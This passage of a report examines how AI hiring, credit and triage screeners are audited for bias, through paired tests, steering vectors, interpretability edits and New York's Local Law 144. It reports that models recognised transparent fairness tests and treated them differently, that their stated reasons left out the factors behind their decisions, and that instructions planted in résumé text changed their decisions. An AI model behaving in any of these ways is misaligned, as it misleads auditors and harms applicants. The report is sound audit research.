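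Suppose an employer decides in advance that a gap of up to 2 percentage points between Black and white candidates is too small to matter. This limit is called the equivalence margin. The employer then submits pairs of identical résumés, and in a tenth of the pairs the screener accepts only one of the two:

| Pairs | Only the white candidate accepted | Only the Black candidate accepted | Gap | Detection floor | 90% confidence interval |
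|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 26 | 24 | 0.4 points | 4.0 points | −1.9 to 2.7 |
| 5,000 | 260 | 240 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points | −0.3 to 1.1 |
| 50,000 | 2,600 | 2,400 | 0.4 points | 0.4 points | 0.2 to 0.6 |

The first test finds no significant difference, but the real gap could easily be 2.5 percentage points. If 10,000 Black candidates applied, 250 of them would lose an interview because of a gap that size. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the employer, who can call the gap acceptably small only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin, here −2 to 2 points. The test with 500 pairs doesn't meet this requirement. The test with 5,000 does, and so does the largest test, even though its gap is statistically significant.

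The employer must set the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise it could choose one just wide enough to pass. Setting the margin also means deciding how much unequal treatment to tolerate, which is not a statistical question. Passing the test would not make a consistent preference for white candidates lawful.

Vohra and Ravikiran used the effects Lukk published as their equivalence margins. The margin for rankings was 0.067 places, about the same as one applicant in 15 dropping one place. Their first hiring sample was much too small to rule out a gap of that size, so they added 600 more groups of four applications, each ranked by all five models. Across both samples, the gap between Black and white applicants was 0.008 places, and the equivalence test ruled out any gap larger than 0.052.

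| Disguised rankings | Detection floor | Does the test exclude a penalty of 0.067 places? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, first sample | 0.251 places | No |
| Hiring, both samples | 0.074 places | Yes |
| Lending | 0.132 places | No |
| Triage | 0.232 places | No |

The result therefore excludes a ranking penalty of the published size in hiring, but does not exclude one in lending or triage. The hiring result is less certain because the researchers decided to collect more data after seeing their first estimate, though they had fixed the margin beforehand. It is also weaker evidence about Asian applicants, because the researchers compared Black and white applicants, whereas Lukk had found the ranking penalty for Asian claimants. For ratings, the researchers excluded an advantage of the published size in all three fields.

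They also tested whether their analysis could detect a disparity by planting differences of known size in the triage rankings. It recovered 0.48 standard deviations when they planted 0.50, and 0.19 when they planted 0.25. When they planted 0.10 and 0.05, it recovered 0.08 and 0.03, but both confidence intervals included zero. The method can therefore detect large disparities, but not one as small as the disputed penalty, which is about 0.06 standard deviations.

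### When the model recognises the test

In every transparent ranking, the models gave all four applicants the same rank. They also did this when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood. Ties are a natural answer when the applications are otherwise identical and the instructions allow ties, so we can learn little from them about how a model treats race.

Vohra and Ravikiran also asked the models, in an open question, what the request was for. The answers described 89% of the transparent rankings as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 2% of the disguised ones. The models never gave tied ranks in the disguised rankings, so all the evidence about ranking came from those.

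It is hard to measure whether models recognize a fairness test. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes that included a fairness test, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised rankings. But they also chose it for 74% of a control set with no racial contrast, so including it in the list probably led the models to choose it.

An employer should be cautious if a vendor's evidence of fairness is that its screener treats identical résumés identically. The screener might do this in an obvious test and still treat people differently when their résumés vary, as real ones do.

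### What these tests leave out

A name is a weak cue for race because it may also suggest social class or foreign origin, and Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure whether the models associated each name with the intended race. Even after controlling for demographic signals, Yin and colleagues found that models favored some names over others, so a tester who uses only one or two names per group could mistake a bias toward one name for a bias toward the group. The right names also depend on the country, and an employer in India might need surnames that signal caste.

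Real applications contain other cues. *Beyond the Name* (2026) showed that language models could infer ethnic and cultural background from résumés without names, though this does not prove that the information affects their decisions. Lukk cites research in which models expressed positive views of African Americans but made highly negative associations when dialect conveyed race. A tester who changes only the name would miss such effects. Testers can find only the assumptions they think to test for, which is one reason to examine a model's internals as well.

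Paired tests also can't detect a bad proxy. The health algorithm that used spending to measure need did not receive patients' race, so changing the race in a patient's record would not have affected the score. Comparing how often real patients from each group were selected might have revealed the problem.

Synthetic profiles let researchers change only the name, race or sex, but they are simpler than real ones. An and colleagues used standardised résumés for entry-level jobs and warned that their results might not apply to skilled or managerial positions. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 profiles in each field, so even thousands of requests covered a narrow range of applicants.

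The prompts were also minimal. The rating prompt asked for the priority of "an application under review" as a single number, without giving a job description or selection criteria. A deployed screener might have pages of instructions and reason before it answers. The results therefore apply to the systems as configured in the experiment, and an employer would have to test its own.

### Designing a defensible test

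A deployer that wants to use paired tests as grounds for reducing human review should test the system it will actually run, with its full prompt, its usual settings and realistic cases. Vohra and Ravikiran's experience suggests four further requirements:

1. **Several formats.** The tester should include every format the workflow uses. If the software first scores applicants and then ranks the best of them, a test of the scores is not evidence about the ranking. In rankings, each group should appear equally often in each position.
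2. **Disguised cases.** Applications should differ in quality and content, with names rotated among them so that the tester can still isolate the effect of the name. A control set with no demographic contrast shows how often the method raises a false alarm.
3. **Planted effects.** The tester should add a disparity as small as the margin and confirm that the analysis finds it. This requires enough cases. If one pair in ten gets different answers, it takes about 2,000 pairs to bring the detection floor down to 2 percentage points.
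4. **Balanced subsamples.** Every group must have the same mix of applications in each part of the test, including the smaller follow-ups.

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a serious error in a smaller hiring test with reworded instructions. Under one of the new wordings, Black applicants averaged 3.01 points and white applicants 3.43. But the test schedule had paired the Black names with weaker applications. Under the original instructions, the same two sets of applications had averaged 2.96 and 3.39, so the new wording made almost no difference to the racial gap.

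## Looking inside the model for assumptions that input tests miss

A language model can answer direct questions about bias correctly and still associate groups of people with particular roles. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 three standard bias tests and found little or no bias. For example, when a passage didn't contain the answer to a question about two people, GPT-4 chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

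The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair social groups with good or bad words. In their version, they gave a language model a list of words and had it write one of two group names beside each. In one response, GPT-4 put "white" beside all eight positive words, such as "wonderful", and "black" beside all eight negative ones, such as "awful". They used more than 33,000 prompts to test eight models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found biased associations for 19 of them.

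In a second test, the model had to make decisions. It wrote short profiles of two people and then gave each of them one of two roles. GPT-4 tended to recommend the white candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. The decisions were less biased than the word lists, so an association can suggest where to look for harm but doesn't measure it. It may not even predict which group is disadvantaged, since several later models have favoured Black applicants in hiring tests.

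Wagh and Srivastava (2025), in *The Dentist is an involved parent, the bartender is not*, reworded an existing test to hint at people's identities instead of stating them. For example, "a gay man" became "Paul, who attended with his husband". The new version, ImplicitBBQ, has 32,637 questions. GPT-4o was less accurate on it than on the original in four of six categories, with the largest falls for sexual orientation (95.0% to 87.8%) and race (96.8% to 90.7%). Its accuracy rose slightly for religion and socioeconomic status.

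GPT-4o named a person 16% of the time, up from 5%, on questions about race where the right answer was that nobody could tell. These figures don't measure how often it named the person a stereotype would suggest. Some rewrites also lost information, such as one that replaced "a man and a woman" with "Taylor and Morgan".

### Changing a concept inside the model

Both of these tests depend on finding the right words. A tester with access to the model's internals can change the concept directly.

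As a language model reads a loan application, each of its layers represents every word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, and moving the activations along it has much the same effect as making the text more feminine or more masculine. A steering vector is a list of numbers that moves them in that direction. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, use such vectors to audit decisions:

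1. **Collect examples.** The tester runs contrasting texts through the model, such as stereotypically feminine and masculine descriptions, and records the activations.
2. **Compute the direction.** The simplest method subtracts the average activations for one set of texts from the average for the other. Cyberey and colleagues also give more weight to texts that the model itself links strongly with one side.
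3. **Add the vector during a decision.** The tester removes any explicit mention of gender from the application, cancels the gender signal that remains in the activations, and adds the vector in varying amounts.
4. **Measure the output.** The tester fits a straight line to the results. Its slope is the model's sensitivity to the concept.

The third step changes the activations *h* to:

h′ = h − ρu + λv

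Here *v* is the steering vector, *u* is *v* scaled to length 1, and ρ is the gender signal already present. The tester chooses λ, from −1 (masculine) to +1 (feminine). Suppose a model estimates a 34% probability that an applicant is a bad credit risk when λ is −1, 30% when it is 0 and 26% when it is +1. The slope is −4 percentage points per unit of λ, whereas it would be zero if gender made no difference.

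### Trials, loans, admissions and diagnoses

Cyberey and colleagues tried the method on four simulated tasks:

- **Trials:** convict or acquit a defendant, or choose between life in prison and death, given only one statement in either African American or mainstream white English.
- **Credit:** rate 1,000 loan applicants from a German dataset as good or bad risks.
- **Admissions:** accept or reject university applicants based on their name, grades, activities and recommendation letters.
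- **Diagnosis:** answer medical exam questions about patients.

The experiments used three small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, and specialised models for law, finance and medicine. In admissions and diagnosis, steering and ordinary input tests both found little bias, mostly less than 1 percentage point. This is evidence that steering doesn't find bias everywhere.

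In credit, steering the model revealed a dependence on gender that some input tests had missed. To check whether it was real, the researchers added first names to ordinary applications, using US birth records to measure how strongly each name indicated sex. The table shows the effect on predicted bad credit, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the model rated women as safer borrowers.

| Model | Sex stated in the application | Strongly gendered names | Steering |
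|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3 (finance) | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

The sizes aren't strictly comparable, because the first two columns compare women with men and the last is a slope. But for Llama and the finance model, the results using names supported the steering result over the test that stated the applicant's sex. The name results also show that a better input test could have found the bias without access to the model's internals.

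The evidence from the trials is weaker. For Saul-7B, the legal model, a change of dialect raised the conviction rate by 2.9 points, while steering towards the Black end of the race direction gave a slope of 19.7. With a vector built from different texts, the slope was only 4.6. Steering suggested that all four models were harsher on Black defendants, but the dialect test supported this for only one of them. When the researchers stated the defendant's race outright, all four models convicted Black defendants 6 to 15 points less often than white ones. A court could not safely conclude from these results which group the models disadvantage.

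### Realistic hiring prompts and internal edits

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used similar directions to remove bias. They first gave four open-weight models simple hiring prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate. The rates at which these models recommended an interview differed by race by about 2 percentage points or less.

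The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

Karvonen and Marks tried four instructions against bias, including one that warned specifically against favouring historically disadvantaged groups, but none worked reliably. Removing the diversity language from Meta's description didn't help either. Asking the three commercial models for brief reasoning eliminated the racial gap, but it returned when they also told the models to be highly selective. An employer's screener could therefore pass a fairness test and then become biased after someone adds a sentence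 about accepting only the top 10% of candidates.

Even with names removed, the models favoured candidates in alumni groups from Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown or Emory. Derek Mobley's résumé also listed Morehouse.

The internal edit moves each résumé's activations to a neutral point on the race and gender directions. For one direction, the formula is:

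h′ = h − (h·u − b)u

Here *h·u* is the position of the activations along the direction *u*, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. The researchers applied the edit at every layer and every word. They computed the directions from Anthropic's synthetic decision scenarios, not from résumés. The edit still cut the gaps in the four open-weight models to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. It also reduced the bias linked to colleges.

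The edit also lowered Gemma-3 12B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 3.7 points, though two other models each lost less than half a point. With the realistic prompts, it raised Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain all of this 13.5-point rise. If two groups were the same size and the edit closed a 15-point gap between them, the largest gap the paper reports, the average would move by at most 7.5 points, as long as the new rate lay between the old ones. The edit seems to have made the model more likely to accept candidates from both groups, so an employer would have to check whether the model still chose suitable people.

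Later studies support the finding about bias more than they support the remedy. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues tested seven models on the same set of résumés. Five favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-associated names, but by only 3 to 5 points. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women on Japanese résumés, even when the prompt told them to ignore name and gender. The newest models may differ, since Gao and colleagues found no significant racial gap for OpenAI in 2026.

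None of these studies retested the internal edit. Karvonen and Marks describe earlier work by Nguyen and Tan in which a similar edit removed about half the racial bias in two smaller models but worked poorly when the prompt template changed.

### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

An employer may not find a screener's assumptions by reading its explanations. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when they changed the candidate's apparent race or sex, and the model's reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

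In one pair, the model recommended interviewing Tamika Williams because skills from a mainly military career were "transferable". It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company. Each explanation sounds reasonable unless it is compared with the other, and a real recruiter would see only one of them.

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for unstated reasons behind a model's decisions. A language model suggests factors that might matter and writes versions of each case with and without them. The method then checks whether the decision changes and whether the reasoning cites the factor. On 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

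The search also found preferences that a human tester might not think to look for. Two Gemma models approved loan applications written in a formal tone 3 to 4 percentage points more often than informal ones. The search can still miss factors that the language model doesn't suggest. When the researchers planted secret biases, it detected 85% of them.

A factor mentioned in a model's explanation may not have affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast's explanations often mentioned applicants' demographics, sometimes adding that they were irrelevant to the loan. A paired-input test would show whether the demographics affected the decision.

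### Whether a direction means what its label suggests

A steering vector can represent more than one concept, a problem that *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) addresses. The race vector for the trials came partly from tweets in African American English and their mainstream equivalents, so it might also capture informality. If a model is harsher towards informal speech, an auditor could mistake that harshness for a response to race alone.

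Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) raise a related objection in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They found that very different vectors could have nearly the same effect on a model's output, including two sentiment vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions. So a vector can work without being the one the model uses to represent the concept. This is less serious for an audit than mixed concepts, because a part of the vector that has no effect on the output can't create a false sign of bias.

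To check for mixed concepts, testers can rebuild the vector from unrelated texts. Doing so barely changed Llama's credit result (−4.82 instead of −5.11) but greatly reduced Saul's slope in the trials. Testers can also measure side effects. In the credit task, Cyberey and colleagues found that steering changed the influence of factors such as credit history by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding names changed it by up to 0.07.

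Another objection is that steering may put a model in a state that no real application would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common ways of altering activations pushed them outside their natural range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate pathways that real inputs never activate, so the model gives the expected answer for the wrong reason.

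In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four models to see whether a test could find them. Their best method restricts later parts of the model to normal activity and checks whether the answer stays the same. It worked well when individual neurons left their usual range, but was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of their activity was unusual.

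Cyberey and colleagues found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on activity outside the normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one grammar test. They deliberately made that test harsh by excluding the direction known to carry the relevant information.

Cyberey and colleagues reduce the risk by scaling their vectors to the range of gender or race signals in ordinary text. Their test with first names addresses it better, because it altered nothing inside the model. An auditor can treat a steering result as a lead and look for realistic applications that produce the same effect. If steering has no effect, that doesn't prove the model is fair, because it may represent a concept in a way that no single direction captures.

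### Access for outside auditors

Most employers that use a closed commercial model can't run these tests, because the developer doesn't share the model's internals. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even outside auditors get very limited access to internals, and only at the developer's discretion. Deployers of open-weight models can do the tests themselves or hire someone to run them.

Auditors may be able to test a closed model's internals without having a copy of it. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* suggests that they could work in a secure room, or use software that runs their tests but prevents copying. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that full access may be suitable when the decision to deploy a model depends on the results. The same reasoning applies beyond dangerous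 capabilities, to a deployer that wants test results to justify less human review.

Apollo Research (May 2026) gave another reason to look inside the model. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and evaluators who see only its answers could miss this. For a hiring audit, evaluators would also need the employer's full prompt.

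## Hiring: testing the whole screening system

An employer can test the screener it has built on a commercial model even if it can't see inside the model. The employer chooses the job requirements, the prompt, the answer format, the order of the résumés and the cutoff. Any of these choices can change who gets an interview, and a vendor's test of the model alone doesn't cover them.

Suppose an employer screens software engineers with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, shortlists everyone who scores at least 73 out of 100, and later switches to MiniMax-M3. In tests by Roy and colleagues, MiniMax-M3 gave an engineer who met every requirement an average score of 72.0, but shortlisted that engineer every time when asked for a decision. By keeping the old cutoff, the employer would now reject a qualified engineer whom the new model would shortlist.

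### Six ways to ask about the same résumé

Roy and colleagues tested how much the form of the question matters. They started with one résumé for each of 14 jobs in information technology, law, health-care operations, medicine and education. Each résumé met all the job's requirements and nothing more. They removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones, which gave 210 résumés. Fifteen specialists checked the variants, with an average agreement of 81%, so a few of the answers treated as correct are open to dispute.

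Four open-weight models judged the résumés in six formats:

- shortlist or reject;
- a rating from 1 to 5;
- a score from 0 to 100;
- a checklist that marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear;
- a choice between two résumés; and
- a ranking of four.

When three qualifications changed, the 100-point scores responded most reliably, followed by the ratings and then the yes-or-no shortlisting decisions, which can stay the same even when the assessment of a candidate changes a lot.

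Scores contain more information, but the employer has to choose a cutoff. Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff that best reproduced each model's own shortlisting decisions. They measured the match by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of shortlisted résumés the cutoff keeps and the share of rejected résumés it excludes. Guessing would get 50%.

| Model | Best cutoff | Balanced accuracy |
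|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 53 | 91.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56 | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 78.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73 | 79.9% |

For the last two models, even the best cutoff often contradicts the model's decisions. A close match doesn't prove good judgment either, since MiniMax-M3 shortlisted the engineer who lacked three of the requirements.

The checklist can be wrong about an applicant's qualifications, even though it seems the easiest format to verify because it shows recruiters which ones the model found. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but their detection rate for missing required ones ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A recruiter who reads that an applicant has SQL experience has little reason to check the résumé, so an employer using the weakest model would barely enforce its own requirements.

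The models also ranked requirements that the employer had listed as equals, which is an implicit assumption. In 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model, losing one required qualification changed the score significantly more than losing another. The shortlisting decisions showed such differences in only 15 combinations, possibly because yes-or-no answers contain less information than scores.

When comparing two résumés directly, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second. The increase was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In groups of four, the strongest résumé did best when it came last. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, however, the first applicant benefited. An employer therefore can't correct for order with a general rule. It has to run its own comparisons in both orders, and it could send a pair to a recruiter whenever the winner changes.

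### A fair average with large individual gaps

Roy and colleagues also tested surnames. They compared surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the constitution protects, with other surnames on otherwise identical résumés. They found no statistically significant association with scores or shortlisting. Some individual gaps were nevertheless very large:

| Model and job | Protected-group surname | Comparison surname |
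|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, mid-level IT | Pooja Nadar, 55 | Pooja Duraisamy, 78 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, orthopaedic surgeon | Rahul Damor, 30 | Rahul Tiwari, 70 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, senior legal | Sneha Yadav, 78 | Sneha Jha, 55 |

In the first and third rows, the two scores fall on opposite sides of that model's best cutoff, so only one of the two candidates would get an interview.

These cases are evidence that the model's scores are unstable. They are not evidence of caste bias, because the researchers picked them after seeing the results, and anyone who searches thousands of scores will find some extreme pairs. The third gap also runs the other way. Equal treatment of surnames on average does not help a rejected applicant, so an employer should report both the average gap and how often changing the name moves an applicant across the cutoff in either direction.

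A screener also has to ignore requests to change its rules from people who have no right to change them. In the same study, unauthorised requests, whether from employees or in résumé text, often changed the models' decisions. This happened much less often when permissions were kept separate from the résumé text, though the effect varied by model. Because the protection comes from the software around the model, only a test of the whole system can show whether it works.

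### Pairs with a known better candidate

Nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed, and past hiring decisions are a poor substitute. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by constructing pairs in which the better candidate is known. Roy and colleagues adapted their method.

The researchers collected 186 job descriptions from Greenhouse, a recruitment platform, and had a language model list the required and preferred qualifications in each. The model then wrote a basic résumé with exactly the required qualifications. Removing one, two or three of these produced a weaker candidate, and adding preferred qualifications produced a stronger one. In each pair of résumés, one candidate has all the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more, so a sound screener should choose that candidate.

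A second test compared two versions of a résumé that had the same qualifications but different wording and different signs of race and sex, such as a name or an award from a professional association. The right answer in this test is to choose neither.

They gave both kinds of pair to nine models, all from 2025 or earlier. This table shows how often five of them chose the better candidate. The lower figure in each range is for résumés written by Claude and the higher one for résumés written by Gemini.

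| Model | One qualification differs | Two differ | Three differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

Newer and larger models generally did better, so current ones may well beat these figures. The first column matters most for a popular job, where many applicants differ by a single qualification.

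For the median model, 93% of errors were refusals to choose between candidates, and 7% were choices of the weaker candidate. If a recruiter examines every tie, a refusal takes some extra time. If the screener works unsupervised, the tie has to be broken some other way, and the better candidate may lose under whatever rule the employer wrote.

When the résumés of equally qualified pairs contained demographic information, most models abstained in fewer than 90% of cases. When awards or memberships made race and sex explicit, the models wrongly preferred white men in 14% of cases and candidates from the other groups in 24% on average. White men again did worst when the researchers forced a choice. However, GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups, and the pattern shrank or reversed for a German-speaking sales job. Some models cited "better formatting" to justify their choice when the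 formatting was much the same.

An employer needs to test a screener on both equal and unequal pairs, because one that always declined to choose would score perfectly on the equal pairs and zero on the unequal ones. Llama 3.3 70B showed a milder form of this problem. For software engineering jobs, it correctly declined to choose in 96% of equal pairs but found the better candidate in only 72% of unequal ones.

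On real résumés, which were anonymised and came from a Reddit forum, the rate of correct choices fell by an average of 9 percentage points. Castleman and colleagues also randomised the order of each pair, which is good practice for measuring an average but can hide the effect that Roy and colleagues found. A model that is right 95% of the time in one order and 65% in the other would average 80%, but an employer that always lists earlier applicants first would not get that average.

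A larger limitation is that the method covers only easy comparisons. Recruiters mostly choose between people with different strengths, such as one with six years' experience and no degree and another with a degree and two years' experience. The test includes no such pairs. The method also defines merit by the job description, so if an employer demands a degree that the job doesn't need, a screener that rewards the degree will pass. Neither study checked whether the preferred candidates would have done the job better, so neither can replace a comparison of scores with later job performance.

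Still, almost any employer could run this test, because it requires no hiring records or access to the model, and the employer can use its own job postings. As with paired-input tests, the employer should run the test on the system it will use, including the cutoff and the treatment of ties.

### The four-fifths guideline

Constructed pairs show how a screener treats cases that a tester has designed. To see what happens to real applicants, auditors usually compare selection rates. If a screener advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the rates are 50% and 35%, and the selection-rate ratio is:

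35% ÷ 50% = 0.70

Under a long-standing US guideline, federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The women's ratio of 0.70 is below 0.80, so it would call for an explanation. If 40 women were selected, the ratio would just reach the threshold. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the guideline is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination.

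The ratio is easy to calculate, which explains much of its appeal, but it can mislead in both directions:

| Selected from the first group | Selected from the second group | Ratio | What the ratio hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | The gap is one or two people and could easily be chance |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,100 of 10,000 | 0.82 | The second group has 900 fewer people selected |
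| 98 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.92 | The second group's rejection rate is five times as high |

It also doesn't account for qualifications. A ratio of 0.70 might reflect a legitimate requirement if the women in the first example had less relevant experience, and even a ratio of 1.00 could conceal discrimination if they had more. A screener that picked applicants at random would get an almost perfect ratio without measuring anything about them.

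*AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, distinguishes paired-input tests from measurements of selection rates. If a decision flips when only the name changes between two otherwise identical applications, the name caused the flip, but this doesn't show the selection rates among an employer's real applicants. An employer can't infer either result from the other.

### New York's rule: no audit, no use

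New York City has made testing the selection-rate ratio a condition of using automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits screening job candidates or employees seeking promotion with an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results before using the tool and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice, which it can do on its careers page. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is the closest thing in American hiring to the rule this report examines.

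The audit is narrow. The auditor calculates selection rates and ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median for the whole sample. The law doesn't require the auditor to test the tool's accuracy, its target, or the effects of the prompt and the order of the résumés. It doesn't cover disability or age either, so an audit could satisfy the law without examining the kind of age bias Derek Mobley alleges against Workday.

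An audit based on the median score can miss differences in who gets selected. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published audit would show a ratio of 1.00, meaning no difference. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio among those selected is 0.25.

Local Law 144 also doesn't set a pass mark. The city's own rules give an example of a valid audit in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 on a "culture fit" score. That figure is based on just 12 people, three of whom scored above the median. The law would require the employer in the example to measure the gap and publish it, but not to collect more data, change the tool or stop using it. Other discrimination laws would still apply.

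### Which employers escape the law

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer does one of three things:

1. relies on the tool's output alone;
2. gives the output more weight than any other criterion; or
3. uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and the interview and work sample 30% each needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, it may not need one, although the software and its effect on many applicants could be almost the same. The exemption shouldn't apply if the employer relies on the score alone at the stage that decides who reaches the interview. But the employer decides for itself whether it is exempt, and an applicant has no formal way to challenge that conclusion. Colorado's rules,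 by contrast, presume that a score influenced the decision once the employer has seen it.

This discretion makes compliance almost impossible to measure. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may have broken the law, but they may also have used no such tool, decided theirs was exempt, sent notices by email, or posted the audit somewhere the students didn't find it.

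Some employers may have had a tool audited and kept the results private. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum fine of $547,500 a year, at $1,500 a day. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit with a low ratio might help someone bring one. An employer with bad results could therefore decide that it is cheaper not to publish them. This would also help explain why nearly all the ratios in the early audits were above 0.8.

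### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for audits and found 116, published in 44 reports up to early November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if any one of them is below 0.8.

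Many of the audits were weak evidence even by the law's modest standard. The law lets employers pool data, and readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. Two companies may use the same tool with very different cutoffs, so a pooled ratio may not be accurate for either. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data instead. Some used a random-number generator to produce the applicants' scores, so their audits didn't test the tool.

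Missing information about applicants was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios, which can change the results substantially. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and the auditor has excluded 25 people of unknown race. If all 25 were Black and the tool rejected them, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 125, or 36%, and the ratio would be 0.72.

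Using this kind of worst case, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was still 28%. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it didn't know the backgrounds of the vast majority of applicants.

### The comptroller's review and the city's response

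The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline to make one, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

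All 32 companies had published something. This kind of check can't detect an employer that uses a tool but publishes nothing, and applicants are unlikely to report that employer because they don't know the tool exists. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers are complying.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts the bias audits that the law requires, so it stands to gain if employers expect stricter enforcement. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review bias audits more carefully and ask employers to demonstrate their tools.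 But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a way to find violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the comptroller had identified.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that, in a speech before an October council hearing on AI, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws.

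New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but doesn't change the audit requirement. More inspectors could find missing notices and badly made audits. They could also ask employers to prove how much weight they give a score, which applicants can't ask them to do. But if a properly conducted audit shows a ratio of 0.33, Local Law 144 gives the city no power to stop the employer from using the tool.

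## Credit: reasons, missing outcomes and fairer alternative models

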